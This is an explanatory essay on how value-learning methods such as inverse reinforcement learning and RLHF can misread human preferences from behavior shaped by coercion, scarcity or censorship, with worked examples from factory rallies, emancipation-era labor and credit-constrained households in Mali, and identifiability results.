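# Inferring Human Values from Behavior under Coercive or Distorting Institutions

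## What value learning infers, and from which records

Value learning is any method by which an AI system estimates what people want or value from data about them. Nobody has managed to write down everything people care about in a form a machine could use, so engineers instead collect records of what people do, such as the routes drivers took, the answers paid raters gave, and the sentences people published.

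The people in those records lived under institutions, which are lasting systems of rules and enforcement that govern what people may do and what they risk or give up by doing it. States, labor systems, markets, and family orders are examples. The records include the work of a farmhand who could not legally leave the estate and the novels of a writer whose work had to pass a censor. If engineers treat such records as direct evidence of what a person values, their estimate will partly reflect the institution.

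### Demonstrations, comparisons and text

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The reward function defines success by assigning a numerical score to states or actions. A designer can easily write one for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Writing one for driving is harder because a driver trades off many things at once. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example of a task whose trade-offs are difficult to specify.

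Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), looks for a reward function that would explain a person's behavior. The analyst describes the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows each action. A computer then tries a candidate reward function, calculates how someone pursuing it would act, and adjusts it until the predicted behavior matches the person's actual behavior as closely as possible. Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust show in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published use they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travelers weigh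 traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Demonstrations help only where somebody can perform the task, but many people who couldn't steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still recognize a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network scored each clip, and the researchers fitted the scores so that a wider gap between two clips meant a higher predicted chance that the contractor would pick the higher-scoring one, much as Elo ratings are used to predict who will win a chess game. They also allowed for a 10 percent chance that an answer was random. They then trained the simulated robot to earn high scores, and it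 learned the backflip from about an hour of human judgment.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3. Their team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's own answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and tuned GPT-3 to score well on it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned model with 175 billion. The researchers said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and themselves, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

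RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, describes it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Many teams also use an AI model to make judgments that contractors used to make, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI judgments behind the latest systems. The judging model also learned from human records, so its judgments still depend on what those records contain.

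All of this comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about governors, senators and executive orders. Pretraining is value learning only in a loose sense, because nobody states a preference for the machine's benefit. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model that imitates human text may learn roughly what people mean by evaluative words such as "honest" or "helpful". If so, it matters a good deal who wrote the text and who was free to write.

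### The shared assumption

Demonstrations, comparisons and many other signals fit one template. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of them as a choice from a set of options, and a roughly sensible one. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the act amounts to a comparison between the two. Even a row of shoes by the front door carries information, because somebody took the trouble to line them up. In its simplest form the template is

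P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

C is the choice set, the options the person could in fact take. The reward function r gives each option a score, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows, mistakes become very rare. If β is 1 and two options are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time. A value learner starts with many observed choices and infers the r that would make them likely. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody lists the options in a demonstration, so the analyst has to guess C, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference, which is a serious concern for coerced behavior.

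In value learning, behavior is a noisy sign of a stable preference. The idea comes from economics, where preferences that cannot be observed directly are inferred from choices, on the assumption that a person preferred the chosen option to the others available. Economists call these revealed preferences, and Tan and colleagues trace both IRL and RLHF to this tradition. Afriat's theorem, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) connects to IRL, gives a test for whether a record of choices could come from someone who maximizes a utility function. Roughly speaking, a utility function that rises with every good fits the record exactly when the revealed preferences do not form a cycle. The test takes the budget as given, so a tenant whose landlord sets both his wages and his rent could pass it, and the result would not show the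 landlord's influence.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. They are less confident about value-laden questions, where people often form an opinion on the spot or answer without having one. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random noise would mostly average out, but the inconsistency in these ratings did not, even though the raters were under no particular threat.

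### Choice, preference, value and welfare

A person's choices, preferences, values and welfare are easy to confuse, but they diverge under pressure. Suppose a woman accepts a night job in a warehouse. Her choice is the act of taking the job, which is visible in the payroll. Her preference is her ranking of this job above the others on offer, given what she knows. Her values are the considerations behind the ranking, such as being home when her children wake up or not owing money to her brother. Her welfare is how well her life goes, and the job may be bad for it even if she ranks it first.

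Kreitner (2021), in *Anti-preferences*, a critique of how economists and lawyers use the concept of preference, describes two gaps in any inference from choice to welfare. The first is between choice and preference, because choices also depend on beliefs and constraints. A man who steps into the road thinking it is clear does not prefer to be run over. A poor family may pay less for a medicine than a rich family, even though the medicine matters more to the poor family's happiness, because what people pay depends on what they have. The second gap is between preference and welfare, which differ when people are badly informed or formed their preferences under oppressive conditions.

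Some theorists deny that preferences are distinct from choices. Kreitner quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, for whom "Pandora prefers b to a" means only that Pandora chooses b. This position is consistent, but it implies that coercion can never hide anyone's preference. Most economists, as Kreitner notes, take the milder view that choices are evidence of preferences, given assumptions about beliefs and constraints. Correcting for an institution's effect on choices requires this milder view.

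Values are a further step away. A preference only ranks options, Tan and colleagues argue, whereas a value such as honesty or health has content, and people construct their preferences out of such values as the occasion demands. Sometimes the construction fails. Their example is a person choosing between a democratic country where she is at serious risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms, who may be unable to rank the two at all. A standard reward function will still give each a number. (The vocabulary does not help: in reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, a "value" is a forecast of future reward and has nothing to do with ethics.)

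Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, mostly skip these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers, gathered 576 others from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values were a central concern. Of these, 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values". Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent and principles in 9 percent. About 91 percent didn't specify whose values they meant, 87 percent used some form of utility maximization, and 53 percent treated values as static.

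Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Three of the four starting papers have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so a sample drawn from their citations was bound to lean toward preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper dealt in preferences or principles and 75 percent of the time on whether it defined values. They agreed only 51 percent of the time on whether it treated values as static, so the 53 percent figure is less reliable. The finding about missing definitions is more reliable, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the same habit of treating preferences as values in concrete form. A researcher who equates what people value with what they choose cannot model how an institution makes the two differ.

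### Five routes into the data

An institution can remove options. If a town's only grocer stocks one brand of bread, an outsider who assumes the store sold other breads will infer from its sales ledger that residents prefer that brand and dislike rye.

An institution can penalize an option without removing it. The person then weighs the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance that the institution imposes it. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so a Danish family that keeps its old car may well want a new one. In the two-option example above, an expected penalty of 2 on the better option would cut its chance of being chosen from 73 percent to 27, and an analyst who didn't know about the penalty would get the ranking backwards. Analysts can sometimes correct for a penalty they know about. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham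 and colleagues, who built the Danish tax into their model, estimated what buyers wanted, and computed what would happen at other tax rates. They could do this because Denmark publishes its taxes. An analyst studying people who live under a secret police would have no published penalties to work from.

An institution can change what people say. For example, an employee tells her manager that she likes the new open-plan office, but tells her husband something else. This is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of social or political pressure. Her private preference is what she would express if her answer could have no consequences for her, and the manager's question doesn't change it.

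An institution can change which records survive. If a hotel deletes its bad reviews, only sincere reviews from satisfied guests remain, so checking each one for honesty would not reveal the problem. AI developers do something similar to their own data, without a censor. Ghafouri and colleagues note that annotation projects treat items on which raters disagree strongly as low quality and filter them out, and so lose cases that were hard for good reason.

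An institution can also change the preferences themselves. For example, a school steers every girl toward secretarial work from the age of eleven, and at eighteen some of them want to be secretaries. They would say so in an anonymous survey, and they would still choose the work if every other course were open and free. Their preference is endogenous, meaning that the institutions they live under partly caused it.

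An analyst has to know which of these happened, because they need very different corrections. Correcting for missing options requires knowing what was really on offer, and correcting for penalties requires knowing their size and likelihood. Correcting for a falsified answer requires a way of asking that removes the consequences, but this would not recover a deleted review. In all four cases there is normally a preference behind the record, so the analyst's estimate can be accurate or inaccurate. Whether the surviving data can identify that preference uniquely is a separate, mathematical question.

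The school case is different because perfect measurement would correctly show that the eighteen-year-old wants to be a secretary. Every school shapes its pupils somehow, so anyone who calls that wish distorted must first name a baseline, meaning the real or imagined conditions against which to judge it. Philosophers disagree about whether such adaptive preferences, which people form in response to restricted options, should count for less, and more data on what the girls want will not settle the question.

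More than one route can also operate in a single life. A clerk who praises the leadership at staff meetings for twenty years may be lying at first and sincere by the end, but the minutes would read the same throughout.

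## Choices made with few options or under threat

Limited options and threatened penalties are hard to correct for because records of behavior seldom show them. A payroll lists who worked, but not what other work was open to them or what would have happened if they had stayed away.

### Constraints, threats and offers

A constraint is the absence of an option, as when a ballot lists only one candidate. A threat leaves the option in place but attaches a penalty to it to influence the choice, while an offer attaches a benefit. A threat need not be made by one person to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* count "violators will be prosecuted" as a threat because it is a conditional claim meant to motivate whoever reads it. "If it rains tomorrow, I'll kill you" is also conditional, but it can't motivate the listener in this way because the listener has no control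 over the rain.

Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart because the same words can make either one. For example, a manager might tell a worker that people who attend Saturday's rally will get their bonus. In a still influential 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, which is how things would go for the person in the normal course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline, and an offer if accepting it would leave them better off. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint is making a threat, since the pedestrian would normally keep both her wallet and her life. The manager is making a threat if workers normally get the bonus anyway.

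It is hard to decide what counts as normal. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, describes Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed comparing the proposal with what would happen without the proposer's own contribution. Nozick himself raised a harder case, in which a slave owner beats a man every day and then proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the man does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick's solution was to use whichever of the two courses the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat but also brings a moral judgment into the definition. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* explains that other theorists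 start from what the person expects to keep, wants to keep or has a right to keep. These can differ even for a single possession, such as a wallet.

### The worker and the rally

Suppose a factory worker would rather stay home on Saturday than attend a political rally, by 1 unit on the reward scale. The factory punishes absence with a penalty worth 30 units but catches only one absentee in ten, so the expected penalty is 3. If attending is worth 0, staying home is now worth 1 − 3 = −2. Under the logistic choice rule from the previous section, with β = 1,

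P(attend) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88.

The worker attends about 88 percent of the rallies. An analyst who has the attendance sheets but doesn't know about the penalty would infer the worker's preference from the odds of attending. The natural logarithm of those odds, 0.88 to 0.12, is about 2, so the analyst would conclude that the worker prefers attending by 2 units. In fact, the worker prefers staying home by 1 unit.

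An analyst who knows the penalty can subtract it. The worker's preference for attending is 2 minus the expected penalty, which gives −1, the right answer, when the penalty is 3. Without that knowledge the subtraction gives a range. If the penalty could be anything from 0 to 5, the preference could be anything from +2 to −3, and the same sheets could belong to an enthusiast, to someone who doesn't care, or to someone who hates rallies. A longer run of attendance sheets would fix the 88 percent more precisely and leave the range as wide as before. (Records from a second factory with a different penalty might narrow it, under assumptions that need their own discussion.)

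The punishments give the analyst some evidence about the size of the penalty, but not much. In a thousand invitations, this worker would be absent about 119 times, and the factory would punish about 12 of those absences. If the expected penalty rose to 10, the worker would miss about one rally in 8,100, and the factory would punish one absence in about 81,000 invitations. A very effective threat therefore leaves almost no punishments to count. When the penalty is large enough, the threat becomes in effect a constraint, because the worker behaves almost exactly like someone who has no way of staying home.

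The worker's choice also depends on the penalty they expect. If they believe a rumor that the factory catches half of all absentees, they act on an expected penalty of 15, but an analyst using the true figures would subtract only 3.

Nozick's baseline doesn't affect this arithmetic. A bonus worth 3 for attending would produce the same 88 percent as a penalty worth 3 for staying away, because the choice rule depends only on the gap between the two options. An analyst therefore can't tell from attendance figures whether the factory was threatening its workers or rewarding them. The baseline matters when the analyst decides which incentives to subtract. Most people would say that a threat of arrest hides what workers think of their jobs, but few would say the same of an ordinary wage. An analyst who subtracts the threat but not the wage has chosen a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

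### Wrong lists of options

An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, bigger bag in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

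Some mistakes of this kind are easy to catch. If a person does something the robot thought impossible, its list of options was clearly wrong, and it can fall back on some safe behavior. But the robot can't detect a mistake this way if its list contains everything the person could do, plus some things she couldn't. Freedman and colleagues sorted the remaining mistakes by whether the robot's list omits real options, includes unavailable ones, or does both, and by whether the best option across the robot's list and the person's actual list was open to her.

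They tested each combination in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person, who disliked lava and long journeys, picked the best of the paths available to her. A simulated robot then inferred her reward function twice, once with a correct list of those paths and once with a wrong one, and acted on each result. Regret is how much worse the robot did with the wrong list, judged by the person's true reward function. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes makes the robot more confident of something true.

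| The robot's list of options | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Wrong in both directions | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Wrong in both directions | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of the mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of nearly 25.

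Suppose a labor office gives a man two choices, a mine and a quarry where the work is even more dangerous, and he picks the mine. An analyst who has never heard of the quarry assumes he could have been a clerk or a shop assistant, and so infers that he likes danger, when in fact he chose the less dangerous job. In the grid simulation, the person also had two bad options and took the path with slightly less lava. The robot's list of options left out the other bad path and included several shorter, safer ones, so the robot concluded that she was seeking out lava and long journeys.

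Adding the quarry to the list would help by showing the analyst that the man had avoided at least one worse job. This is why the researchers advise assuming a long list of options when in doubt. The advice is sound for a robot that has to guess, but it only moves the analyst from the last row of the table to the one above it. The clerk's job is still on the list, so the analyst still thinks the man turned it down.

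The first two rows mirror each other exactly. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would pick the same option from either list, and each list is equally likely to be the real one, the expected regret is zero, because every harmful mix-up is offset by an equally helpful one with the lists swapped. Coercive institutions tend to violate the first condition. When a government bans the newspaper most people would have bought, they buy a different one, and the analyst faces a case from the lower part of the table.

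The exact numbers deserve little weight because the grids were toy examples and the researchers drew most of the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In one further grid, they gave the person a plausible human habit of considering only paths that ended at the goal. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so she took a long one through lava, and this small misunderstanding about which paths she considered produced a regret of 0.67. The worst case doesn't depend on grids, since the man in the mine would mislead any learner that treats a choice as a comparison with the alternatives.

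Transport researchers face the same problem with real people. A city has an enormous number of possible routes between two addresses, and nobody records which ones a driver considered. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, that a flexible reward function can absorb the effect of unavailable alternatives, so that a closed road looks like a road drivers dislike. Analysts can avoid listing whole routes by modeling a trip as a series of choices at junctions, but they still have to know which roads were open. If soldiers had closed a bridge and the analyst didn't know, the model would assign the bridge a low reward, as if drivers disliked it. It would predict their routes quite well while the bridge was closed, but not after it reopened.

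### Work before and after emancipation

In 1860 about 4 million people in the United States were enslaved, 13 percent of the population. An analyst who studied plantation records and assumed the workers were free to stop would have inferred that they cared little for rest or for time with their children. Emancipation provides a rare check on that inference, because the same people decided how much to work once no owner could whip them.

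The economists Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that the labor supplied by former slaves fell by almost one-third after emancipation, according to *output inefficiency* (2019), a blog post on the economics of slavery. *After Slavery* (O'Brien, 1981), a review of Ransom and Sutch's *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) and four other books, describes how this happened. Freed people slowed down, took women and children out of the fields, resisted corporal punishment and changed employers after the harvest. They especially disliked gang labor, in which planters had organized enslaved people into closely supervised, high-intensity groups. Between 1867 and 1870, they forced most planters to replace it with sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot for a share of the crop.

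After the Civil War, planters tried to keep gang labor going by paying roughly two and a half times the ordinary wage, but such arrangements were still uncommon because the premium was generally too small to make up for the work, according to *One Giant Leap* (Hornbeck and Logan, 2025). This is better evidence about workers' preferences than any plantation ledger, since they could turn the money down and mostly did.

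Economic historians have argued about the size of the fall ever since. In *The Value of Freedom*, Ng and Virts (1989) repeated the calculation with the same method and got a different result, partly because they weighted the 1880 hours by the 1880 population, whereas Ransom and Sutch had used the 1860 population. They attributed most of the fall to women and children. Hornbeck and Logan think the figure for women is too high, because many women moved from field work into unpaid work for their families. Ng and Virts found little hard evidence that the 1880 hours figure was too low. They also noted that another historian's estimate of hours on slave plantations was well above the 1860 average used in the comparison. Using that estimate would make the fall larger.

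Planters had extracted effort as well as hours, and freed people may also have worked less intensely in each hour, though Ransom and Sutch dispute that productivity fell. In the economic history blog post *The Baptist Question Redux*, Pseudoerasmus (2015) complains that historians confuse output per year, per day and per hour, and argues that the question needs direct observations of how much cotton freed people picked in a day or an hour.

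Agricultural output in the slave states dropped by 33 percent between 1860 and 1880, but the cause is less certain. Hornbeck and Logan report that Ransom and Sutch attributed the drop to freed people working less, not to wartime destruction. The economic historian Margo points out that Ransom and Sutch also thought Southern incomes had been unusually high in 1860, so part of the later drop in income was a return to normal. O'Brien cites Ransom and Sutch's estimate that freed people earned 30 percent more than they had received as slaves, and people with more income often choose to work less. Some of the reduction in work may therefore reflect higher pay, and the rest the end of coercion. On either explanation, enslaved people had worked different hours from those they would have chosen.

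An analyst also can't treat the hours people worked in 1880 as the hours they wanted to work. O'Brien describes how Southern whites passed laws known as black codes to control Black workers, and refused to sell them land. The army and the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency set up to help former slaves, denied rations to able-bodied people and punished those who refused to sign labor contracts. Country merchants, who were often the only source of credit, required their debtors to concentrate on cotton. An analyst looking at a sharecropper's fields might conclude that the sharecropper preferred growing cotton to food, when his creditor had made that choice.

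Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, measure the effect of slavery by comparing free and enslaved workers in 1860. They assume that the two groups had the same preferences and abilities, and so attribute any difference in how the groups lived to slavery. They use the postwar record only to check their model's predictions, because the war, military occupation and the beginnings of Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation laws, would distort a before-and-after comparison. The differences in 1860 are large. Free people tended to avoid counties with a climate suited to malaria, while the enslaved population was denser there. An analyst who assumed that people lived where they wanted to would have concluded that enslaved people were indifferent to malaria or preferred places where it was common.

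Their model treats staying in slavery as a choice made under threat. A person stays if

V(slavery) ≥ p · V(freedom) − (1 − p) · c,

where each V is the value of a life, p is the chance that an escape succeeds and c is the punishment if it fails. Suppose freedom is worth 100, a failed escape costs 50 and life in slavery is worth 0. The person will run if the chance of success is above one in three and stay if it is below. Allen and colleagues found that enslavers reported a smaller share of people as fugitives in counties farther from the North, where escape was harder. A count of escapes alone would suggest that people in Mississippi wanted freedom less than people in Maryland did.

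The researchers estimate that an owner would have had to raise an enslaved worker's pay by 1,192 percent to get the worker's consent to the same life. Letting people choose how much to work, while they remained enslaved in every other way, would have been worth as much to them as a 361 percent raise. These figures leave out violence and humiliation, so the researchers regard the total as a lower bound. The estimate also assumes that enslaved and free workers had identical preferences, which can't be checked against the plantation records. The assumption is reasonable, and it lets the researchers use free workers' choices in place of the choices that enslaved workers never had.

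### Scarcity that looks like impatience

The merchants who lent to sharecroppers charged 30 to 70 percent more for goods bought on credit than with cash. A man who bought flour on those terms in March, to pay at harvest, would look very impatient to anyone who didn't know that his family had run out of food. He couldn't borrow on better terms, though nobody had threatened him.

Economists often measure patience by offering people small sums of money. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) reports an experiment in Mali in which people chose between 300 West African francs (about 60 US cents) in a week and an amount today that ranged from 50 to 400 francs. Someone who takes the money today only if it is at least 200 francs seems to value money in a week at about two-thirds of money now. Economists usually interpret that fraction as a discount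 factor, a fixed feature of the person's preferences. This assumes that people ignore the rest of their finances when they choose.

Dean and Sautmann show that if people take the rest of their finances into account, their choices between money now and money later can reflect the interest rate they face rather than their patience. Imagine two people who each earn 3 in each of two periods and can save or borrow at zero interest. Suppose an extra unit of spending is worth less the more a person already spends (formally, utility is the logarithm of spending). The patient one cares equally about both periods and spends 3 in each. The impatient one cares half as much about the second period, so she borrows 1, spending 4 now and 2 later. She cares less about the second period, but she will have less to spend then, and the two effects cancel. Both people therefore value a little extra money now exactly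 as much as a little extra later, and both would choose 300 francs in a week over any smaller amount today.

Suppose the patient man can neither borrow nor save. His child falls ill, and after paying the clinic he has 2 to spend this week and 4 next week. Money today is worth twice as much to him as money next week, so he will take 151 francs now over 300 in a week. An experimenter who ignored the clinic bill would estimate his weekly discount factor at one-half, the same as the impatient woman's. In a week when his income was high and his expenses were low, he might appear unusually patient on the same test.

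The theory's predictions depend on how hard it is to borrow and save. If people ignore their outside finances, or can borrow and save freely at a fixed rate, their answers shouldn't vary with a good or bad week. If they can't borrow or save at all, their answers should vary with income and emergencies but not with savings, because they have none. If borrowing becomes more expensive as savings run down, their answers should vary with all three.

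To find out which was true, Dean and Sautmann used data from the fall of 2012 on 1,013 households in Bamako, the capital of Mali. Interviewers asked about income and spending every week, and the head of each household answered the money questions on four consecutive visits. People gave more patient answers after unexpected income and when they had more savings, and less patient answers after setbacks such as an illness or a theft. This matches the case where people can borrow but borrowing gets more expensive. Households were also less patient in weeks when they spent more, mainly because of emergencies, food and other necessities.

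Other evidence is mixed. Dean and Sautmann count five earlier studies that found a link between measured patience and people's finances and three that did not. They attribute the disagreement partly to differences in the people studied, the questions asked and how often researchers collected data. Their own sample was likely to show a link, because the survey served a health program for poor families with young children and excluded any household in which someone had a savings account or a salaried job. The results show that a shortage of credit can look like impatience among people like these, but they do not show that it explains every impatient answer. In the model, only a person's circumstances change, but hardship may also change how people think.

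The same problem affects a well-known sign of present bias, a special weakness for immediate rewards. Economists often infer this bias when people choose inconsistently, taking a smaller, earlier sum if it is available today but waiting for a larger one if both payments are in the future. A household that has just had an expensive week might answer the same way without any such bias, because it expects next week to be more normal.

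Repeating the questions helps only in special cases. If a household could neither save nor borrow, its good and bad weeks would balance out over a long enough period, and a researcher could infer its discount factor from its average answer. For households like those in Bamako, which can do a little of both, the average also depends on the interest rate. In the simple two-period example, a researcher could recover the discount factor by also learning how much the person spent in each period and how much an extra franc was worth to them at each level of spending.

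## What behavior alone can and cannot reveal

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. The factory worker's preference about rallies was not identifiable from attendance sheets alone, because the sheets didn't show the penalty. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have worked out how far this ambiguity extends, and some of it remains even without threats.

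To infer a reward function, an analyst needs a behavioral model, which is a rule, such as the logistic choice rule, for predicting how a person with any given reward function would act. If two reward functions lead to the same predictions, no amount of behavioral data can distinguish them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) defines a model as determining the reward function "up to" a set of changes if those changes, and only those, leave the predicted behavior the same. Some of these changes are harmless, such as adding 5 to every reward, because the person still wants the same things in the same order. Others turn a person who likes something into one who doesn't care about it.

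### Different rewards behind the same behavior

A single choice between two options reveals something about how much more a person values one than the other. In a series of choices, people also care about where each action leads, so they compare the total value of each action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything they expect to follow. Their choices reveal the differences between these totals, but not how much of each total comes from the immediate reward.

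Suppose two farmhands decide each year whether to stay in their village or move to a town for good. Both value next year's rewards at 0.9 of this year's. The first doesn't mind moving and doesn't care where he lives, so all his rewards are 0. The second hates moving, which gives him a reward of -9, but he likes the town and gets a reward of 1 for every later year there. At the time of the move, those later years are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9 and exactly cancels the -9. The two men would behave identically, so no record of who moved and when could show which of them likes the town.

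The general version of this trick is called potential shaping. It replaces a reward function r with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ · E[Φ(s′)].

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor (0.9 for the farmhands). E means the average over possible next states. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. For the farmhands it is 0 in the village and 10 in the town, so the move changes the reward by 0 − 9 = −9 and each year in town changes it by 10 − 9 = 1. Each step subtracts the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step adds that potential back. Over a lifetime, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

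Economists have a matching result in dynamic discrete choice, their name for inferring preferences from a series of decisions. In 2002 Magnac and Thesmar proved that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity of this kind, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities, with the same discount factor and the same probabilities for what follows each action, they differ only by a potential. To explain unpredictable choices, economists assume that people have passing reasons the analyst can't observe, while many IRL researchers assume that people get a small reward for varying what they do. Kang shows that the standard versions of both models predict the same behavior, so choice data can't show which explanation is right.

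*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of a reward function behavior leaves undetermined. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. Behavior supplies only 20 independent numbers, because the three action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves 10 numbers, one for each state, that the analyst can choose arbitrarily and still find a reward function that fits the behavior.

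Economists usually address this problem by assuming that they already know the reward for one action, called the anchor, in every state. In Rust's model of a bus company, the anchor was replacing an engine. Kang describes the assumption as a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model that assumes the wrong reward for the anchor can still fit the observed behavior perfectly but mispredict behavior in a new environment.

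How much this matters depends on the analyst's question. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any of the equivalent reward functions can be used to compare two courses of action correctly, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. This includes the trivial function that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the worker who attends 88 percent of rallies, those rewards are −0.13 for attending and −2.13 for staying home.

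The answer changes when the environment does. Suppose the authorities start sending newcomers back to the village after a year. The first farmhand still doesn't care whether he moves, but the second would now lose 9 by moving and gain only 0.9 from his single year in town, so he stays in the village. Freer institutions would also be a changed environment, so anyone who wants to know what people would choose under them has to deal with the ambiguity. Anchors are also harder to find under coercion. Analysts often use "do nothing" as the anchor and give it a reward of zero, which is wrong if the institution punishes people for doing nothing.

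### Reward, irrationality and threat

So far the analyst has known how people turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, including skill, forgetfulness and bias. The analyst knows the behavior perfectly and has to find a planner and a reward function that together would produce it.

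Any reward function can fit a person's observed behavior if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that behavior. A man who keeps losing at cards may be trying to win but playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its regret under some reward function that fits the person's behavior is at least half the worst possible.

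Occam's razor, the rule of choosing the simplest explanation, does not reliably rule out absurd explanations of behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so no pair can be much shorter than a description of the behavior. Some absurd pairs are barely longer than that. One combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. In another, the person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do. A third reverses both halves of the second, so that the person always does what they like least.

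A sensible account of behavior takes more words than an absurd one because it must separate what a person wants from where she fails. It might say, for example, that a woman wants to be healthy but forgets her pills. Even if the analyst somehow excluded the absurd accounts, there would still be a rival of about the same length, in which she wants the exact opposite of everything and plans in the exact opposite way.

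The simplicity argument is less rigorous than the first theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has been able to define. But a defender of Occam's razor would still have to explain why a language that favors the sensible account is the right one to use, and observing behavior can't provide that reason. Watching the person in more situations wouldn't necessarily help either, because the description of the behavior would get longer and the absurd pairs could still be built from it.

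Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst needs a normative assumption, one about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't provide. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on well-specified problems.

The same argument works if an unobserved threat replaces irrationality. The factory worker's log-odds of attending were 2, and any preference fits that figure if the analyst assumes a penalty that makes up the difference. For example, the worker's preference could be +5 if the factory secretly imposed a penalty of 3 for attending. Occam's razor is particularly harmful here because the simplest explanation for a full hall is that the workers like rallies and nobody threatened them. An analyst who favors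 simple explanations will therefore tend to mistake compliance for enthusiasm.

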